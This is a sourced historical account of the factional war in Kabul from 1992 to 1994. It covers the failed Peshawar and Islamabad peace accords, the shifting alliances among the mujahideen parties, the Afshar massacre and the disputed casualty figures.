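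It is also unclear who signed the accord. The published text has no signatures. The Afghanistan Justice Project states that leaders in Pakistan signed it on 26 April. The *Peshawar Accord* entry in PA-X, a database of peace agreements, classifies it as "signed/agreed" but describes it as "not signed" in the field that lists the parties. Human Rights Watch reported at the end of 1992 that all the major Sunni leaders had agreed to the new council, which would include Hekmatyar. In 2005 it wrote that most, but not all, of the factions had chosen Mojaddedi as a compromise. Whatever Hekmatyar or his delegates said in Peshawar, he rejected the council's authority once it reached Kabul.

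### The Shia parties and the missing army

The Shia parties took no part in the agreement, and the Afghanistan Justice Project thinks their exclusion helped lead to some of the later fighting. Clause 11 promised Wahdat unspecified ministries, to be chosen by a council of its rivals. The accord did not mention Harakat-e Islami (Harakat), a smaller Shia party with armed men in Kabul and no connection to the Sunni party Harakat-e Inqilab. Wahdat later received two cabinet posts, according to *Mujahidin Attempts to Govern, 1992-95*, from the Library of Congress. By then Wahdat had its own army in western Kabul and was fighting to keep it there.

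PA-X lists no clause in the accord on a ceasefire, the armed forces, disarmament, an international mission or enforcement. The leaders gave the army to Jamiat and the police to Ittihad, and both parties were soon at war with Wahdat. Mojaddedi had no significant force of his own and depended on Massoud's men, units inherited from Najibullah and part of Dostum's militia. The council's authority ended at the edge of Kabul. Mojaddedi promoted Dostum to senior general, hoping to use him as a counterweight to Massoud.

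These troops were also a danger to the city. Human Rights Watch found that Jamiat and Junbish supplied most of the government's forces. It collected evidence of looting by both, and by Ittihad, Wahdat, Harakat and Hezb-e Islami. A BBC journalist saw Dostum's soldiers carrying refrigerators on their backs out of a compound. A former Shura-e Nazar official said that one Jamiat commander, Kasim Jangal Bagh, kept the pay Massoud gave him for his men, who robbed residents instead. Former officials of Jamiat and Junbish confirmed that Junbish forces regularly killed prisoners in 1992 and 1993.

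Mojaddedi tried to extend his two-month term, but he lacked the strength to insist and handed the presidency to Rabbani on 28 June. No later handover took place on the agreed date. Mojaddedi's attempt had already shown the other leaders that a president might try to stay in office, and Rabbani was far better placed to do so because his own party ran the defence ministry.

### Hezb-e Islami against Jamiat and Junbish

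Hekmatyar and Massoud were fighting over who would control the capital. On 5 and 6 May Hezb-e Islami bombarded Kabul from outside in response to its expulsion from the centre. Human Rights Watch counted at least 73 dead in the early May rocketing, most of them civilians. Jamiat and Junbish were also shelling. A Shura-e Nazar battalion commander told the Afghanistan Justice Project that in those first days, when no houses were empty, his side fired steadily on eastern districts of the city and Hezb-e Islami responded with rockets that hit the airport, the area around the palace and the Microraion housing blocks.

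Hekmatyar's main public demand was that Dostum's militias leave Kabul. He objected to them as former servants of the communist government, and appealed to Pashtun feeling against an Uzbek force. The Afghanistan Justice Project calls the demand a bluff, because Hekmatyar had himself worked with communist officers since the Tanai coup attempt of 1990. But the demand had a clear military purpose, since Massoud might have been unable to hold the city without Dostum's men. Massoud therefore faced what political scientists call a commitment problem. If he had sent the militias home in exchange for peace, nothing would have prevented Hekmatyar from attacking once they had gone.

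The two sides made a truce on 21 May with the help of a neutral guerrilla party. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the truce created a peacekeeping force to stand between them and that both agreed to withdraw from their battle positions. The truce also removed senior members of the old regime from the interim government, which addressed part of Hekmatyar's complaint. It did not settle the political disputes between the two men.

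Massoud and Hekmatyar held peace talks on 25 May to deal with those disputes. *The Battle for Kabul*, a Human Rights Watch report, says the government initially agreed afterwards to make Hekmatyar prime minister. The accord had allowed him only to nominate someone else. Four days after the talks, a rocket hit Mojaddedi's plane as it approached Kabul, returning from Islamabad. It tore off the nose cone and wounded the co-pilot, but the pilot landed safely. Mojaddedi blamed both Hekmatyar's forces and former agents of Najibullah's government, and said Hekmatyar had earlier threatened to shoot him down. The Library of Congress states as fact that the rocket came from Hezb-e Islami, while Human Rights Watch reports only Mojaddedi's accusation.

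By 30 May Jamiat and Junbish were again fighting Hezb-e Islami in the south of the city, and the agreement had collapsed. Hekmatyar's opponents had good reason to suspect him of ordering the attack on the plane, even if he had not, and no one could carry out an inquiry that both sides would trust. After the government offered Hekmatyar the premiership, he still demanded that Dostum leave, which suggested to Massoud that the office would not satisfy him. But Hekmatyar had reason to doubt the office's value, because as prime minister he would command none of the troops in Kabul.

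In early June Hezb-e Islami shelled every part of the city, while Jamiat and Junbish fired on areas to the south. Hekmatyar launched another assault within a week of Rabbani taking over. By then he held southern Kabul and the north of neighbouring Logar province, with his headquarters at Charasiab, just outside the capital.

### The August bombardment

On 1 August rockets struck Kabul airport. Jamilurrahman Kamgar, a resident who later published his notes from that year, wrote that Hezb-e Islami claimed responsibility over the radio and said it was responding to government shelling of southern Kabul the previous day. He recorded nearly 150 rockets on 2 August and nearly a thousand on 11 August, with at least 250 hits on the airport. Hezb-e Islami fired on the areas held by Jamiat, Junbish, Ittihad, Harakat and Wahdat, which made up almost the whole city.

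Human Rights Watch estimates that the bombardment killed between 1,800 and 2,500 people and injured thousands more. Shells hit the presidential palace, the headquarters of the Red Cross and at least two of its hospitals, and badly damaged the water and electricity networks. Hamid Karzai, then deputy foreign minister, told a journalist on 9 August, "We're just killing each other. It's senseless." On 13 August a Red Cross representative reported that a hospital with 300 beds had 353 patients, and that 38 wounded people had died before the staff could treat them. The United Nations estimated that about 500,000 people had fled Kabul by the end of the summer, mainly because of Hekmatyar's attacks.

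Hekmatyar's aim is uncertain. At the end of 1992 Human Rights Watch described his summer offensive as an attempt to seize power, but in 2005 it concluded that he probably lacked the troops to invade the city and was apparently trying to force the government into a political compromise. The government reported on 10 August that Hezb-e Islami was advancing from three directions, which is some evidence of ground attacks. But the bombardment continued for weeks and hit districts far from the front lines, which fits coercion better than preparation for an assault.

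Nabi Azimi, the former deputy defence minister who had helped Massoud's men into Kabul, wrote in his memoirs that Hekmatyar's gunners could hit military targets but preferred to fire on civilians, to turn them against Rabbani and Massoud. Azimi had worked with Hekmatyar's enemies, but other evidence supports his claim that the gunners could aim accurately. Journalists who visited Hezb-e Islami's positions saw D-30 guns, a relatively precise type of artillery, and one described trained gunners who had observers inside the city to correct their aim. BBC film from May shows Hezb-e Islami artillery accurately hitting Jamiat and Junbish positions. The group's rockets, however, were too imprecise to aim at a single building in a crowded city. From this evidence, Human Rights Watch concluded that Hekmatyar's forces were treating Kabul as one target.

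Najibullah's former officers provided some of the expertise behind the bombardment. The Afghanistan Justice Project names General Wali Shah, who had commanded Najibullah's air defences and had been arrested by the government during the Tanai coup attempt. After his release in 1992 he joined Hekmatyar and commanded a rocket unit in Logar. Jamiat and Ittihad fired back with their own artillery, killing civilians in the south-west of the city.

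Massoud and Dostum together pushed Hezb-e Islami back, and under Pakistani pressure Rabbani agreed to a ceasefire, which took hold on 29 August. The Library of Congress overstates the ceasefire's success in crediting it with more than three months of general peace. Jamiat and Wahdat fought each other in October. In November Hekmatyar's men and fighters from other parties barricaded a power station at Sarobi, 30 miles east of Kabul, cutting off the capital's electricity and the water supply that depended on it. Human Rights Watch also received reports that they stopped food convoys. On 23 November the food minister announced that the city's food and fuel depots were empty.

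The ceasefire had left Hekmatyar's artillery within range of Kabul, so he could resume bombarding the city whenever negotiations went badly for him. After August the government also had much more reason to fear what he would do with a share of power. The factions signed more than half a dozen ceasefires between April 1992 and the following March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Afghan Rivals Agree on Power-Sharing Plan*.

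### Ittihad against Wahdat in west Kabul

Ittihad and Wahdat had both joined the new government, at least nominally, but they were fighting each other within weeks. In the race for the capital, each had occupied neighbourhoods and public buildings in the west of the city, and each wanted to drive the other out. Sayyaf's headquarters were in Paghman, just west of Kabul, and his men had to pass through the districts where Mazari's followers lived to reach the centre.

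Accounts differ on how the fighting between Wahdat and Sayyaf's Ittihad began. Some observers told Human Rights Watch that fighters began tearing down posters of each other's leaders, and that the arguments grew into gun battles. Azimi dates the first battle to 31 May, when gunmen killed four leading members of Wahdat near the city's grain silo. Shura-e Nazar told Wahdat that Sayyaf's men had done it. Wahdat fighters then stopped the car of an Ittihad commander, Haji Shir Alam. They let him go, but someone shot at the car as it left and killed a passenger. The trouble seems to have begun earlier, though. An elderly Pashtun recalled that Wahdat men detained him in mid-May and put other Pashtuns into a shipping container. He said that shortly after they released him, he heard an explosion and screams, and saw smoke coming from a hole in the container.

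The two parties had other reasons for hostility. Sayyaf's followers held a Wahhabi creed that treats Shia belief as heresy. Iranian agents were helping Wahdat gain as much power as possible in the new state, and Saudis, either officials or private individuals, were apparently doing the same for Ittihad. Before April, neither party held any part of west Kabul, and none of this had led to a war over it.

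Both sides soon began abducting civilians because of their ethnicity. Reuters reported in early June that gunmen at checkpoints were demanding identity papers, which stated the bearer's ethnic group. Wahdat took Pashtuns, along with Tajiks and others, and Ittihad took Hazaras. The captors wanted ransom, forced labour, or hostages to trade for their own people. A Pashtun whom Ittihad held with 30 or 40 Hazara civilians said a gunman opened the door during a battle and fired into the room, killing about ten of them. A health worker treated released prisoners from both sides who had been tortured. The Afghanistan Justice Project found that Ittihad men raped Hazara women and Wahdat men raped Pashtuns.

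Later research has raised estimates of the number of captives. At the end of 1992, Human Rights Watch reported that as many as 1,000 people had been detained and tortured before a June ceasefire. Its 2005 investigation found evidence that the two parties had abducted thousands in the first year. Afghan aid workers published 671 individual cases in 1996, mostly from west Kabul in 1992 and 1993, and one of them said that more than 1,000 people had gone missing there in the first year. Their research focused on Hazaras held by Ittihad, so it cannot show which party took more captives.

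Jamiat commanders, envoys of the president and the Red Cross all negotiated truces, which usually lasted a few days. The treatment of prisoners was one obstacle to a lasting truce. Abdul Haq, the mujahideen commander who served as Kabul's police chief, told a journalist that other commanders arranged a large prisoner exchange in the first week of June, but that it collapsed when each side saw that the other had tortured some of the captives. Mediators also lacked protection, and Kamgar recorded an attack on a government mediator on 2 June. A truce between two parties did not bind a third. Harakat sometimes fought on Wahdat's side, and Hezb-e Islami was firing rockets into the city at the same time.

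Human Rights Watch thinks the leaders could have done more to stop the abuses. When a relative of the Pashtun prisoner went to Paghman to plead for him, Sayyaf had a minister write to the local commander, who let the man go. Mazari and his deputy, Karim Khalili, admitted to journalists that they were holding Pashtun civilians, and Mazari defended this by saying that Ittihad had started it. The Afghanistan Justice Project agrees that the leaders were responsible, but notes that a commander might take his troops to another faction if they tried to reduce his power. A leader could therefore free one prisoner fairly easily, but banning all abductions would have threatened his commanders' income and perhaps their loyalty.

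### Wahdat against Jamiat

Jamiat and Wahdat, partners in the capture of Mazar-e Sharif in March, fell out more slowly, over who would govern west Kabul. By the summer the parties had divided the capital into separate armed camps, each among its own ethnic group. Rabbani and Massoud tried to recruit a national army from the mujahideen rank and file, chiefly to bring the city under government control. The Library of Congress reports that these efforts alienated Wahdat. Its leaders had little reason to see an army under Jamiat's defence minister as neutral, and if they gave up their positions, they would have to rely on it to protect Hazara districts from Ittihad.

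In July Wahdat attacked Jamiat positions and hit the civilian areas around them. Massoud's troops retaliated by shelling west Kabul. Massoud also tried to win over the Shia parties by offering senior military posts to some of their leaders, and Wahdat received its two ministries during this period. In October, however, Jamiat and Wahdat fought repeatedly near Kabul University, and late in the year Jamiat joined Ittihad against Wahdat. Jamiat commanders had been among the main go-betweens in west Kabul, but once their forces were firing on Wahdat, it had no reason to trust a truce they arranged.

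Jamiat had a great advantage in this fight because it held the mountains in the middle of the city. A former senior official of Shura-e Nazar confirmed to Human Rights Watch that its troops regularly fired rockets and artillery from there into civilian areas. A hospital worker said that they shot at anything moving on one of the main streets of west Kabul. A photojournalist who visited the posts saw bored gunners strafe the houses below with anti-aircraft fire, though Tajiks lived there as well as Hazaras. Jamiat cannot plausibly claim that it did not know what was happening. The battalion commander told the Afghanistan Justice Project that observers on the peaks watched the opposing guns through binoculars and reported by radio to the defence ministry. Other witnesses from within Shura-e Nazar said that Massoud gave the orders for its artillery.

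There are also reports of massacre. Another former Shura-e Nazar official described an operation against Wahdat in the Taimani neighbourhood in 1992 and said he later heard a Jamiat commander, Rahim "Kung Fu", boast that his men had killed 300 or 350 people. The evidence for that number is weak, because it rests on one witness recalling a boast years afterwards. The official also said that Rahim took part in killing Hazara civilians, including children, during the operation. Wahdat itself fired heavy artillery into residential areas and held both Tajik and Pashtun prisoners.

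### Rabbani's extension and the December council

Rabbani's four-month term ended on 28 October. The Leadership Council, which represented the parties, extended it by 45 days because the summer's fighting had made it impossible to hold the assembly that was to choose the next government. The reason was genuine, but the extension broke clause 3 of the accord and benefited Rabbani. Although Hekmatyar had done more than anyone to make an assembly impossible, he could now point to a breach by the other side.

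In December Rabbani postponed the assembly again. The Afghanistan Justice Project describes this as an apparent effort to hold on to power and writes that it set off new fighting between Massoud's forces and those of Dostum and Wahdat. The Library of Congress attributes Wahdat's attack to the government's attempts to control the city, and adds that Dostum's units supported it for a time from the other side of Kabul. Massoud's forces quickly repelled them. Dostum's involvement alarmed Massoud more than Wahdat's, because he had relied on Dostum against Hekmatyar since April. There had been signs since the autumn that Junbish was negotiating with Hezb-e Islami, which had demanded Junbish's expulsion all year.

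About 1,400 delegates eventually came to Kabul for what Rabbani called the Council of Resolution and Settlement. On 29 December they elected him president by 916 votes to 59, with 366 abstentions. The Library of Congress describes a comprehensive effort to bring in representatives from every district. Human Rights Watch considers the council unrepresentative of both the factions and the population, and reports that many of those invited stayed away, including the representatives of Junbish, Wahdat and Hezb-e Islami. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the council could have drawn delegates from the whole country without including the factions whose armies surrounded it.

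The length of the new term is disputed. The Library of Congress says that the delegates gave Rabbani two years instead of the eighteen months that the accord prescribed, while Human Rights Watch reports that he intended to serve eighteen months. Clause 12 does mention two years, but for a government on which the Islamic Council had agreed unanimously. *The Islamabad and Jalalabad Accords, March-April 1993*, from the Library of Congress, reports that Rabbani also tried to abolish the Leadership Council that month. Abolishing it would have deprived the other party leaders of the body through which they shared in decisions.

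Only Jamiat, Ittihad and Harakat-e Inqilab accepted the result. Hekmatyar, Mazari, Dostum, Khalis, Gailani and Mojaddedi rejected it and called the election rigged. Mojaddedi had handed over power on time in June, but his successor was now staying on. The delegates had also agreed to set up a parliament with members from the whole country, which won Dostum back for a while. Junbish mostly kept out of the fighting that followed.

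Wahdat left the government and allied itself with Hekmatyar. The alliance crossed ethnic and sectarian lines and joined parties that had been on opposite sides of the August bombardment. It also solved Hekmatyar's main military problem, which was that he had been shelling Kabul from outside since May. His new ally already held much of the west of the city, including the heights above Afshar, between the government's districts and Sayyaf's base in Paghman. Heavy fighting resumed in the third week of January 1993, and in February Massoud and Sayyaf attacked Wahdat's headquarters at Afshar.

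## Failed settlements and changing alliances, 1993–1994

Wahdat had joined the northern alliance of early 1992 on conditions. Before the allies took Kabul, Wahdat's leader, Mazari, signed the Jabul Saraj Accord with them, which the Afghanistan Justice Project describes as a commitment to share power at the centre and give the regions more of it. Mazari later accused Rabbani and Massoud of trying to monopolise power. Wahdat's leaders felt shut out of the important ministries and distrusted both Massoud and Sayyaf.

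Wahdat's alliance with Hekmatyar's Hezb-e Islami gave each party something it lacked. Wahdat had good street fighters but had received few of the old army's heavy guns and senior officers, while Hezb-e Islami had plenty of artillery. After secret talks and a formal agreement, Hezb-e Islami's gunners began firing in support of Wahdat. The two parties also fought to link their territory around Darulaman, in the south-west, and to open supply routes.

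A ceasefire between Hezb-e Islami and the government collapsed in the week of 19 January 1993. At the time Human Rights Watch (1994) blamed Hezb-e Islami for renewing its rocket attacks, but its later investigation found that Jamiat had attacked several Hezb-e Islami positions early that week, before Hekmatyar's bombardment. Turkey, Iran, China and India evacuated their embassies over the next three weeks. In early February the government decided to attack Wahdat, the weaker of its two opponents and the one inside Kabul.

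### The Afshar operation

Afshar is a neighbourhood in west Kabul at the foot of a steep ridge. Wahdat had its headquarters beside the neighbourhood, in the Social Science Institute, and kept tanks and defensive posts on the ridge. According to the Afghanistan Justice Project, Massoud wanted to capture the headquarters and Mazari, and to link the Ittihad districts in the west with the Jamiat districts in the centre, which Wahdat's territory separated.

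The attacking units all formally belonged to Massoud's defence ministry, but Ittihad's men took their orders and pay from Sayyaf. Mohammad Qasim Fahim, the government's intelligence chief, prepared for the attack by contacting Shia commanders around Afshar. According to the Afghanistan Justice Project's interviews with former commanders, dissidents in Wahdat signed secret protocols with Massoud, promising to cooperate and to seize Mazari and his cabinet. Human Rights Watch instead reports that Fahim's agents paid commanders of Harakat, the smaller Shia party, to let the attackers pass their posts and take the summit. Fahim may have done both. Harakat's Hussain Anwari reportedly attended a planning meeting, so his party's cooperation was not a secret within the government.

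Several residents told Human Rights Watch that they left after friends or relatives in the attacking forces warned them of the attack two to five days ahead. Most people in Afshar heard nothing. Wahdat's officials also knew an attack was coming, which weakens any argument that the government kept civilians uninformed to achieve surprise.

Government artillery bombarded west Kabul through the night of 10 February. At about five the next morning, troops climbed the ridge and took it unopposed. Other troops advanced on Afshar from the west and the east. By one in the afternoon Wahdat had lost its main line of defence, and Mazari and his senior commanders fled the institute on foot. An hour later the troops from the west and the east met in Afshar.

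Massoud had captured the headquarters and linked the two areas the government held, but the dissidents had not handed over Mazari. Mazari formed a new line near the city's grain silo and kept most of west Kabul for another two years.

### The killings and the question of command

Most of the shells and rockets fell on houses. None hit the institute, although the attackers' command posts had a clear view of the area. The Afghanistan Justice Project concludes that the bombardment was meant to drive out the population. Massoud might have wanted to capture the building intact, but that would not explain the heavy fire on the homes around it.

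The worst abuses came after the battle, when troops searched the houses. Ittihad's men separated Hazara men from their families, shot some and took others away. One resident told Human Rights Watch that when he protested that he was a civilian, an Ittihad commander answered, "Whether you are a civilian or not a civilian, you are Hazara." A woman told the Afghanistan Justice Project that soldiers shot her son, aged about 11, as she tried to shield him, and then raped her and three others sheltering in her house. Prisoners buried decapitated and mutilated bodies and loaded trucks with their neighbours' belongings. One man said Ittihad kept him as a forced labourer on a mountain outside Kabul until 1996.

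Witnesses also accused Jamiat troops of looting and of arresting Hazaras. Wahdat forces abused people in the area too. An Ittihad soldier said that in the captured institute his unit found a pile of corpses, about 25 male prisoners whom torture had driven insane, and women who said Wahdat men had raped them.

Estimates of the dead rest mainly on a commission that Rabbani's government set up in the summer of 1993, under pressure from Shia leaders, to arrange compensation. Wahdat and Harakat chose its members. Commission officials told Human Rights Watch that families had reported about 800 arrests, that 80 to 200 of the prisoners later came home, and that 700 to 750 never did. These numbers are slightly inconsistent, because 800 arrests less 80 to 200 releases leaves 600 to 720 people missing. The commission also counted 70 to 80 people killed in the streets and about 5,000 looted houses.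 If every missing person died, its figures imply about 770 to 830 deaths. There is no count of the people killed indoors by shelling. The commission's files did not survive the Taliban's capture of Kabul, so nobody can check its figures against them.

Responsibility for the killings is also disputed. Shura-e Nazar's officials defended their bombardments of Kabul in general as a legitimate government's response to attack. The Afghanistan Justice Project answers that the laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks regardless of who started the fighting. It holds Massoud responsible as overall commander and Sayyaf equally responsible because he directed Ittihad's units by radio. The command post was barely two kilometres away, and after months of ethnic abductions in west Kabul, both men could have foreseen what would happen when these troops entered a Hazara district.

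On 12 February, Massoud convened a meeting at the Intercontinental Hotel with Rabbani, Sayyaf and Fahim present, where the leaders ordered the killing and looting to stop and most of the troops to withdraw. By then the worst of the killing was over, and much of the destruction of houses took place after the order. The meeting is therefore weak evidence that the leaders tried to prevent the abuses, though it does indicate fairly well that they knew of them by the second day.

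Particular crimes are harder to assign to particular commanders. Many witnesses said Mullah Ezat led troops in Afshar, but sources disagree about his party. The Afghanistan Justice Project lists him under Jamiat, though one of its witnesses described a commander of that name as an Ittihad man. Human Rights Watch places him under each party in different parts of its report. An Ittihad commander, Abdullah Shah, offered to show investigators mass graves at Sayyaf's headquarters. The Afghan government executed him in 2004 after a trial that human rights groups called unfair.

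### The Islamabad Accord

According to the Library of Congress, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran feared that the war would draw them in and pressed the leaders to negotiate. The negotiations led to the Islamabad Accord of 7 March 1993. Ghafoorzai (1993), Afghanistan's chargé d'affaires at the United Nations, sent its text to the Security Council in *Letter dated 17 March 1993 from the Charge d'Affaires a.i*. The accord kept Rabbani as president and made "Hikmatyar or his nominee" prime minister. Unlike the Peshawar Accord, it let Hekmatyar take the office himself.

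The new agreement also covered several military matters that the old one had ignored.

| Subject | Peshawar Accord, April 1992 | Islamabad Accord, March 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| President | Mojaddedi for two months, then Rabbani for four | Rabbani until the end of June 1994 |
| Prime minister | A second-rank member of Hezb-e Islami | Hekmatyar or his nominee |
| Cabinet | Ministries divided among parties in the text | Prime minister to choose it within two weeks, in consultation |
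| Armed forces | Defence ministry for Jamiat | A Defence Council with two members from each party |
| Heavy weapons | No provision | The council to collect them and move them out of range of Kabul |
| Ceasefire | No provision | Immediate, with monitors from the parties and the Organisation of the Islamic Conference |
| Elections | None in the text | A constituent assembly within eight months, then general elections |
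| Wahdat | Absent; unspecified ministries later | A signatory |
| Junbish | Not named | Not named, and not a signatory |

The accord did not appoint Massoud to any post, but it did not dismiss him either. Later accounts often date his resignation as defence minister to this agreement, but an Agence France-Presse report in The Independent stated that the leaders had postponed a decision on his ministry, the most divisive issue. He would still have lost much of his power if they had carried out the accord, because a Defence Council was to take operational control of the armed forces and form a national army. Each of the eight signatory parties would have held two of the council's sixteen seats, including Massoud's party, Jamiat.

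An annex to the accord left the division of powers open to dispute. It made the president supreme commander, although the accord gave operational control to the council, and it required "mutual consultation" on the chiefs of the armed forces without a rule for deadlock over appointments. A general clause sent unresolved disputes between the president and prime minister to a joint meeting of the president and cabinet. The prime minister would choose the cabinet's members, so Rabbani had reason to fight over every post.

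The leaders counted Rabbani's eighteen months from 29 December 1992, the date of the election most of them had called rigged, which in effect gave him the term he had claimed. Mojaddedi signed with a reservation about the length of the presidency. The UN text records the same reservation from Ittihad's delegate, while a copy held by UCDP (1993) attributes it to Mohammadi of Harakat-e Inqilab.

### Why the accord failed

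Fighting continued in Kabul on the day of the signing, though the Los Angeles Times could not tell whether the fighters at the front had heard of the agreement. Two days later, heavy rocket fire killed or wounded dozens of people. The defence ministry blamed Wahdat and shelled the residential areas Wahdat controlled. The leaders visited Mecca and neighbouring capitals to affirm their commitment to peace, but by the end of March Hezb-e Islami was again attacking Jamiat and Ittihad positions.

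Each side still had to give up its main protection before it could know whether the other would do the same. Hekmatyar needed his artillery to press for a real share of power. Massoud's command of the troops in Kabul protected Jamiat from that artillery. The text set no date or order for the parties to surrender the guns, and the monitors had no force to compel them. The permanent end of hostilities was also to follow the formation of a cabinet, so a quarrel over ministries could delay it.

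Hekmatyar became prime minister but did not take up his post in Kabul. Human Rights Watch reported that by November he still had not entered the city because Massoud's forces, and sometimes Dostum's, opposed it. Its 2005 account says he refused to enter. Both explanations could be true, since without his army he would have depended on his enemies for his safety.

The ceasefire broke down again on 11 May. At Jalalabad on 20 May, the leaders took up the question they had postponed in March. Massoud agreed to give up the defence ministry, which a council of commanders would run along with the interior ministry. Three days later, according to the Afghanistan Justice Project, Shura-e Nazar aircraft bombed Hezb-e Islami positions in southern Kabul, killing ten people, most of them civilians. The dispute over the ministries was still unresolved in mid-November.

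Massoud's resignation formally met Hekmatyar's demand. But his forces had been organised around him for a decade, and he still controlled them without the title. Hekmatyar therefore could not rely on the resignation, and Massoud could not safely hand over his soldiers at any point.

### Dostum joins Hekmatyar

Neither the Peshawar nor the Islamabad Accord gave Dostum's Junbish an office. The Islamabad Accord's Defence Council would have threatened Junbish's artillery without guaranteeing the group a seat, because the accord did not name it as a party. The promised elections might have given Junbish some representation, but they never took place. A spokesman for Dostum complained that Rabbani governed only in the interests of Tajiks.

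Junbish and Hezb-e Islami had been in contact since the autumn of 1992, and by the end of 1993 they had agreed to fight together. On 1 January 1994 they attacked Massoud's forces in Kabul, with Wahdat as their partner. The three called their alliance Shura-e Hamahangi, the Supreme Coordination Council.

The Afghanistan Justice Project calls this an alliance of convenience. Hekmatyar gained aircraft, more heavy guns, and positions in central Kabul, where his men had not held ground since April 1992. Hezb-e Islami built an airstrip in Logar for supply planes. Dostum gained partners who gave him a chance of removing the government that had excluded him. Massoud lost the near-monopoly on air power that his cooperation with Junbish had given him.

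The first six months of 1994 brought especially intense combat in central and eastern Kabul, which a journalist at the time described as the worst since Najibullah's fall. In late June Massoud drove Dostum's troops out of their strongholds in the city and captured hundreds of them, but Hekmatyar kept his base at Charasiab and continued to bombard Kabul. Wahdat split the same year, when Ustad Akbari lost a leadership contest and set up his own faction.

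| Date | Government side in Kabul | Main opponents | Former enemies now on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1992 | Jamiat, Junbish; Ittihad, Wahdat and Harakat nominally | Hezb-e Islami | Junbish, which had fought for Najibullah, and Jamiat |
| February 1993 | Jamiat, Ittihad, Harakat | Hezb-e Islami, Wahdat | Hezb-e Islami and Wahdat; Ittihad and Harakat |
| January 1994 | Jamiat, Ittihad, Harakat | Hezb-e Islami, Junbish, Wahdat | Hezb-e Islami and Junbish |
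| February–March 1995 | Jamiat, Ittihad, some Wahdat forces | Mazari's Wahdat and the Taliban in Kabul; Junbish in the north | Jamiat and the Wahdat forces that left Mazari |

In its report on 1993, Human Rights Watch wrote that Ittihad had been aligned with Hezb-e Islami until January and then switched to Massoud's side. If so, the alliance was very loose, because Hezb-e Islami had shelled Ittihad's areas in August 1992 and Ittihad had fired back.

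Through all these changes, Jamiat never fought beside Hezb-e Islami, and Ittihad never fought beside Mazari's Wahdat. Junbish and Harakat changed allies more readily. Wahdat's departure from the government had shown that a party could join its former attackers within months, so an ally's promise had limited value. Ethnicity and religion explain many of the abuses inside Kabul, but they don't explain the alliances well. The 1994 coalition included Sunni Islamists who were mainly Pashtun, Hazara Shia, and Uzbeks who had served the communist state.

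### Deaths and injuries in Kabul

There is no reliable total for deaths in Kabul between 1992 and 1996. The available figures come from hospitals, the Red Cross and journalists. They cover different periods, and some count only civilians while others include fighters.

| Period | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| First week of June 1992 | 100 dead, 400 wounded | Health officials' reports to a news agency, cited by Human Rights Watch |
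| August 1992 | 1,800–2,500 dead | Human Rights Watch estimate |
| Three weeks of August 1992 | 1,000–2,000 dead, 8,000–9,000 wounded | Red Cross estimate of rocket casualties, cited by the Afghanistan Justice Project |
| 19 January to early February 1993 | 800 dead, 3,500–4,000 wounded | Medical staff; excludes many dead whom families never took to hospital |
| 19 January to about 12 February 1993 | About 5,000 dead, including fighters | Estimate by one doctor at a Red Cross hospital |
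| 19 January to 8 March 1993 | About 1,000 dead | Human Rights Watch; no method given |
| From 11 May 1993 | More than 700 dead in and around Kabul | Human Rights Watch; no method given |
| January–June 1994 | 25,000 dead | Afghanistan Justice Project, citing a newspaper report |
| Three months to late October 1994 | 2,000 dead | Red Cross estimate, cited by the Afghanistan Justice Project |

Estimates of the death toll in early 1993 differ by a factor of five. Hospital figures were certainly too low. A nurse told a journalist on 8 February that staff were too busy treating people to count the bodies, and families often buried their dead where they could. One man told the Afghanistan Justice Project that a Wahdat shell destroyed his uncle's house in February or March and killed nine people, whom he buried in the yard after dark. The cleric of the local mosque said he had prayed over 38 bodies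 that day. But the doctor's figure of 5,000 was one person's unconfirmed estimate for a whole city.

The most important figure, an estimate of 25,000 deaths in the first half of 1994, is also one of the least secure. The Afghanistan Justice Project takes it from a New York Times report of 27 June that year and does not explain who made the estimate or how. Some later accounts put the civilian dead in the offensive at 10,000. The higher figure would mean about 138 deaths a day for six months, compared with about 95 a day for three weeks in the August 1992 bombardment, based on the Red Cross's upper estimate. The fighting of 1994 may have been that much worse, since more factions had aircraft and positions in the centre. The figure may also include wounded people, or deaths from earlier in the war.

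The doubt affects every total for the war. The main figures from August 1992 onwards add up to roughly 5,500 to 10,200 deaths, using only one estimate for each period and leaving out the first half of 1994. They also omit many other months of fighting and people who disappeared after abduction. The Afghanistan Justice Project used press reports to compile a list of seventeen bombardments between 1992 and 1994. The listed deaths total nearly 1,000, although several entries have no death toll. The project says that hundreds of similar attacks took place.

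Amnesty International's *Afghanistan* (1995) estimated that tens of thousands of civilians had been killed since April 1992 and tens of thousands more wounded. The estimate is plausible because many deaths went unrecorded, but no published count confirms it. It covers the whole country, though much of the fighting was in Kabul, where the Afghanistan Justice Project also reports tens of thousands of civilian deaths. No one has shown enough evidence to support a precise figure, such as the 25,000 deaths sometimes quoted for half a year of the war.

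### Displacement and destruction

The evidence for mass flight is better, though these figures are rounded too. Human Rights Watch reports that the city's fighting displaced more than half a million people in 1992 and 1993 combined, a total that overlaps with the UN's estimate of half a million by the end of summer 1992. Amnesty's figure of a fifth of Afghanistan's population driven from their homes by war also includes refugees who fled during the Soviet occupation.

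West Kabul suffered some of the heaviest damage. Much of it was still in ruins in mid-2005, and Human Rights Watch attributes this mainly to the fighting of 1992 to 1996. Afshar was still largely flattened that year, and only some of its former residents had returned. In Karte Nau, in eastern Kabul, a resident recalled that rockets had destroyed the whole area by 1993. These accounts describe individual districts and cannot be used to estimate what percentage of the city was destroyed.

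The factions concentrated the old army's tanks, rocket launchers and field guns on a few neighbourhoods at a time. The UN's special rapporteur on human rights reported that aircraft had dropped cluster bombs and had apparently used highways as runways. Human Rights Watch blamed Hekmatyar's forces for most of the casualties in 1993. The Afghanistan Justice Project attributes a significant part of the physical destruction to Shura-e Nazar.

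Hospitals were overwhelmed and under fire. Jamhuriat hospital closed in June 1992 after explosions blew out its windows, and visiting journalists found surgical patients lying unattended in their own waste. It had reopened by February 1993. That month, another rocket hit a hospital where medical students were taking classes because the university was too dangerous. The United Nations had evacuated its staff from Kabul in August 1992, and they were still absent in November 1993. In October 1993, fighting between rival leaders in Jalalabad blocked one of the two main roads to the capital and caused food shortages.

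### Mazar-e Sharif and Herat

The same parties behaved differently in some other cities. According to the Afghanistan Justice Project, Herat and Mazar-e Sharif were exceptions to the general breakdown, and each had a functioning administration. The UN withdrew its staff from Jalalabad and Kandahar after gunmen murdered four aid workers in February 1993, but kept operating from Mazar-e Sharif and Herat. Hundreds of thousands of refugees returned from Pakistan that year, while people were still fleeing Kabul.

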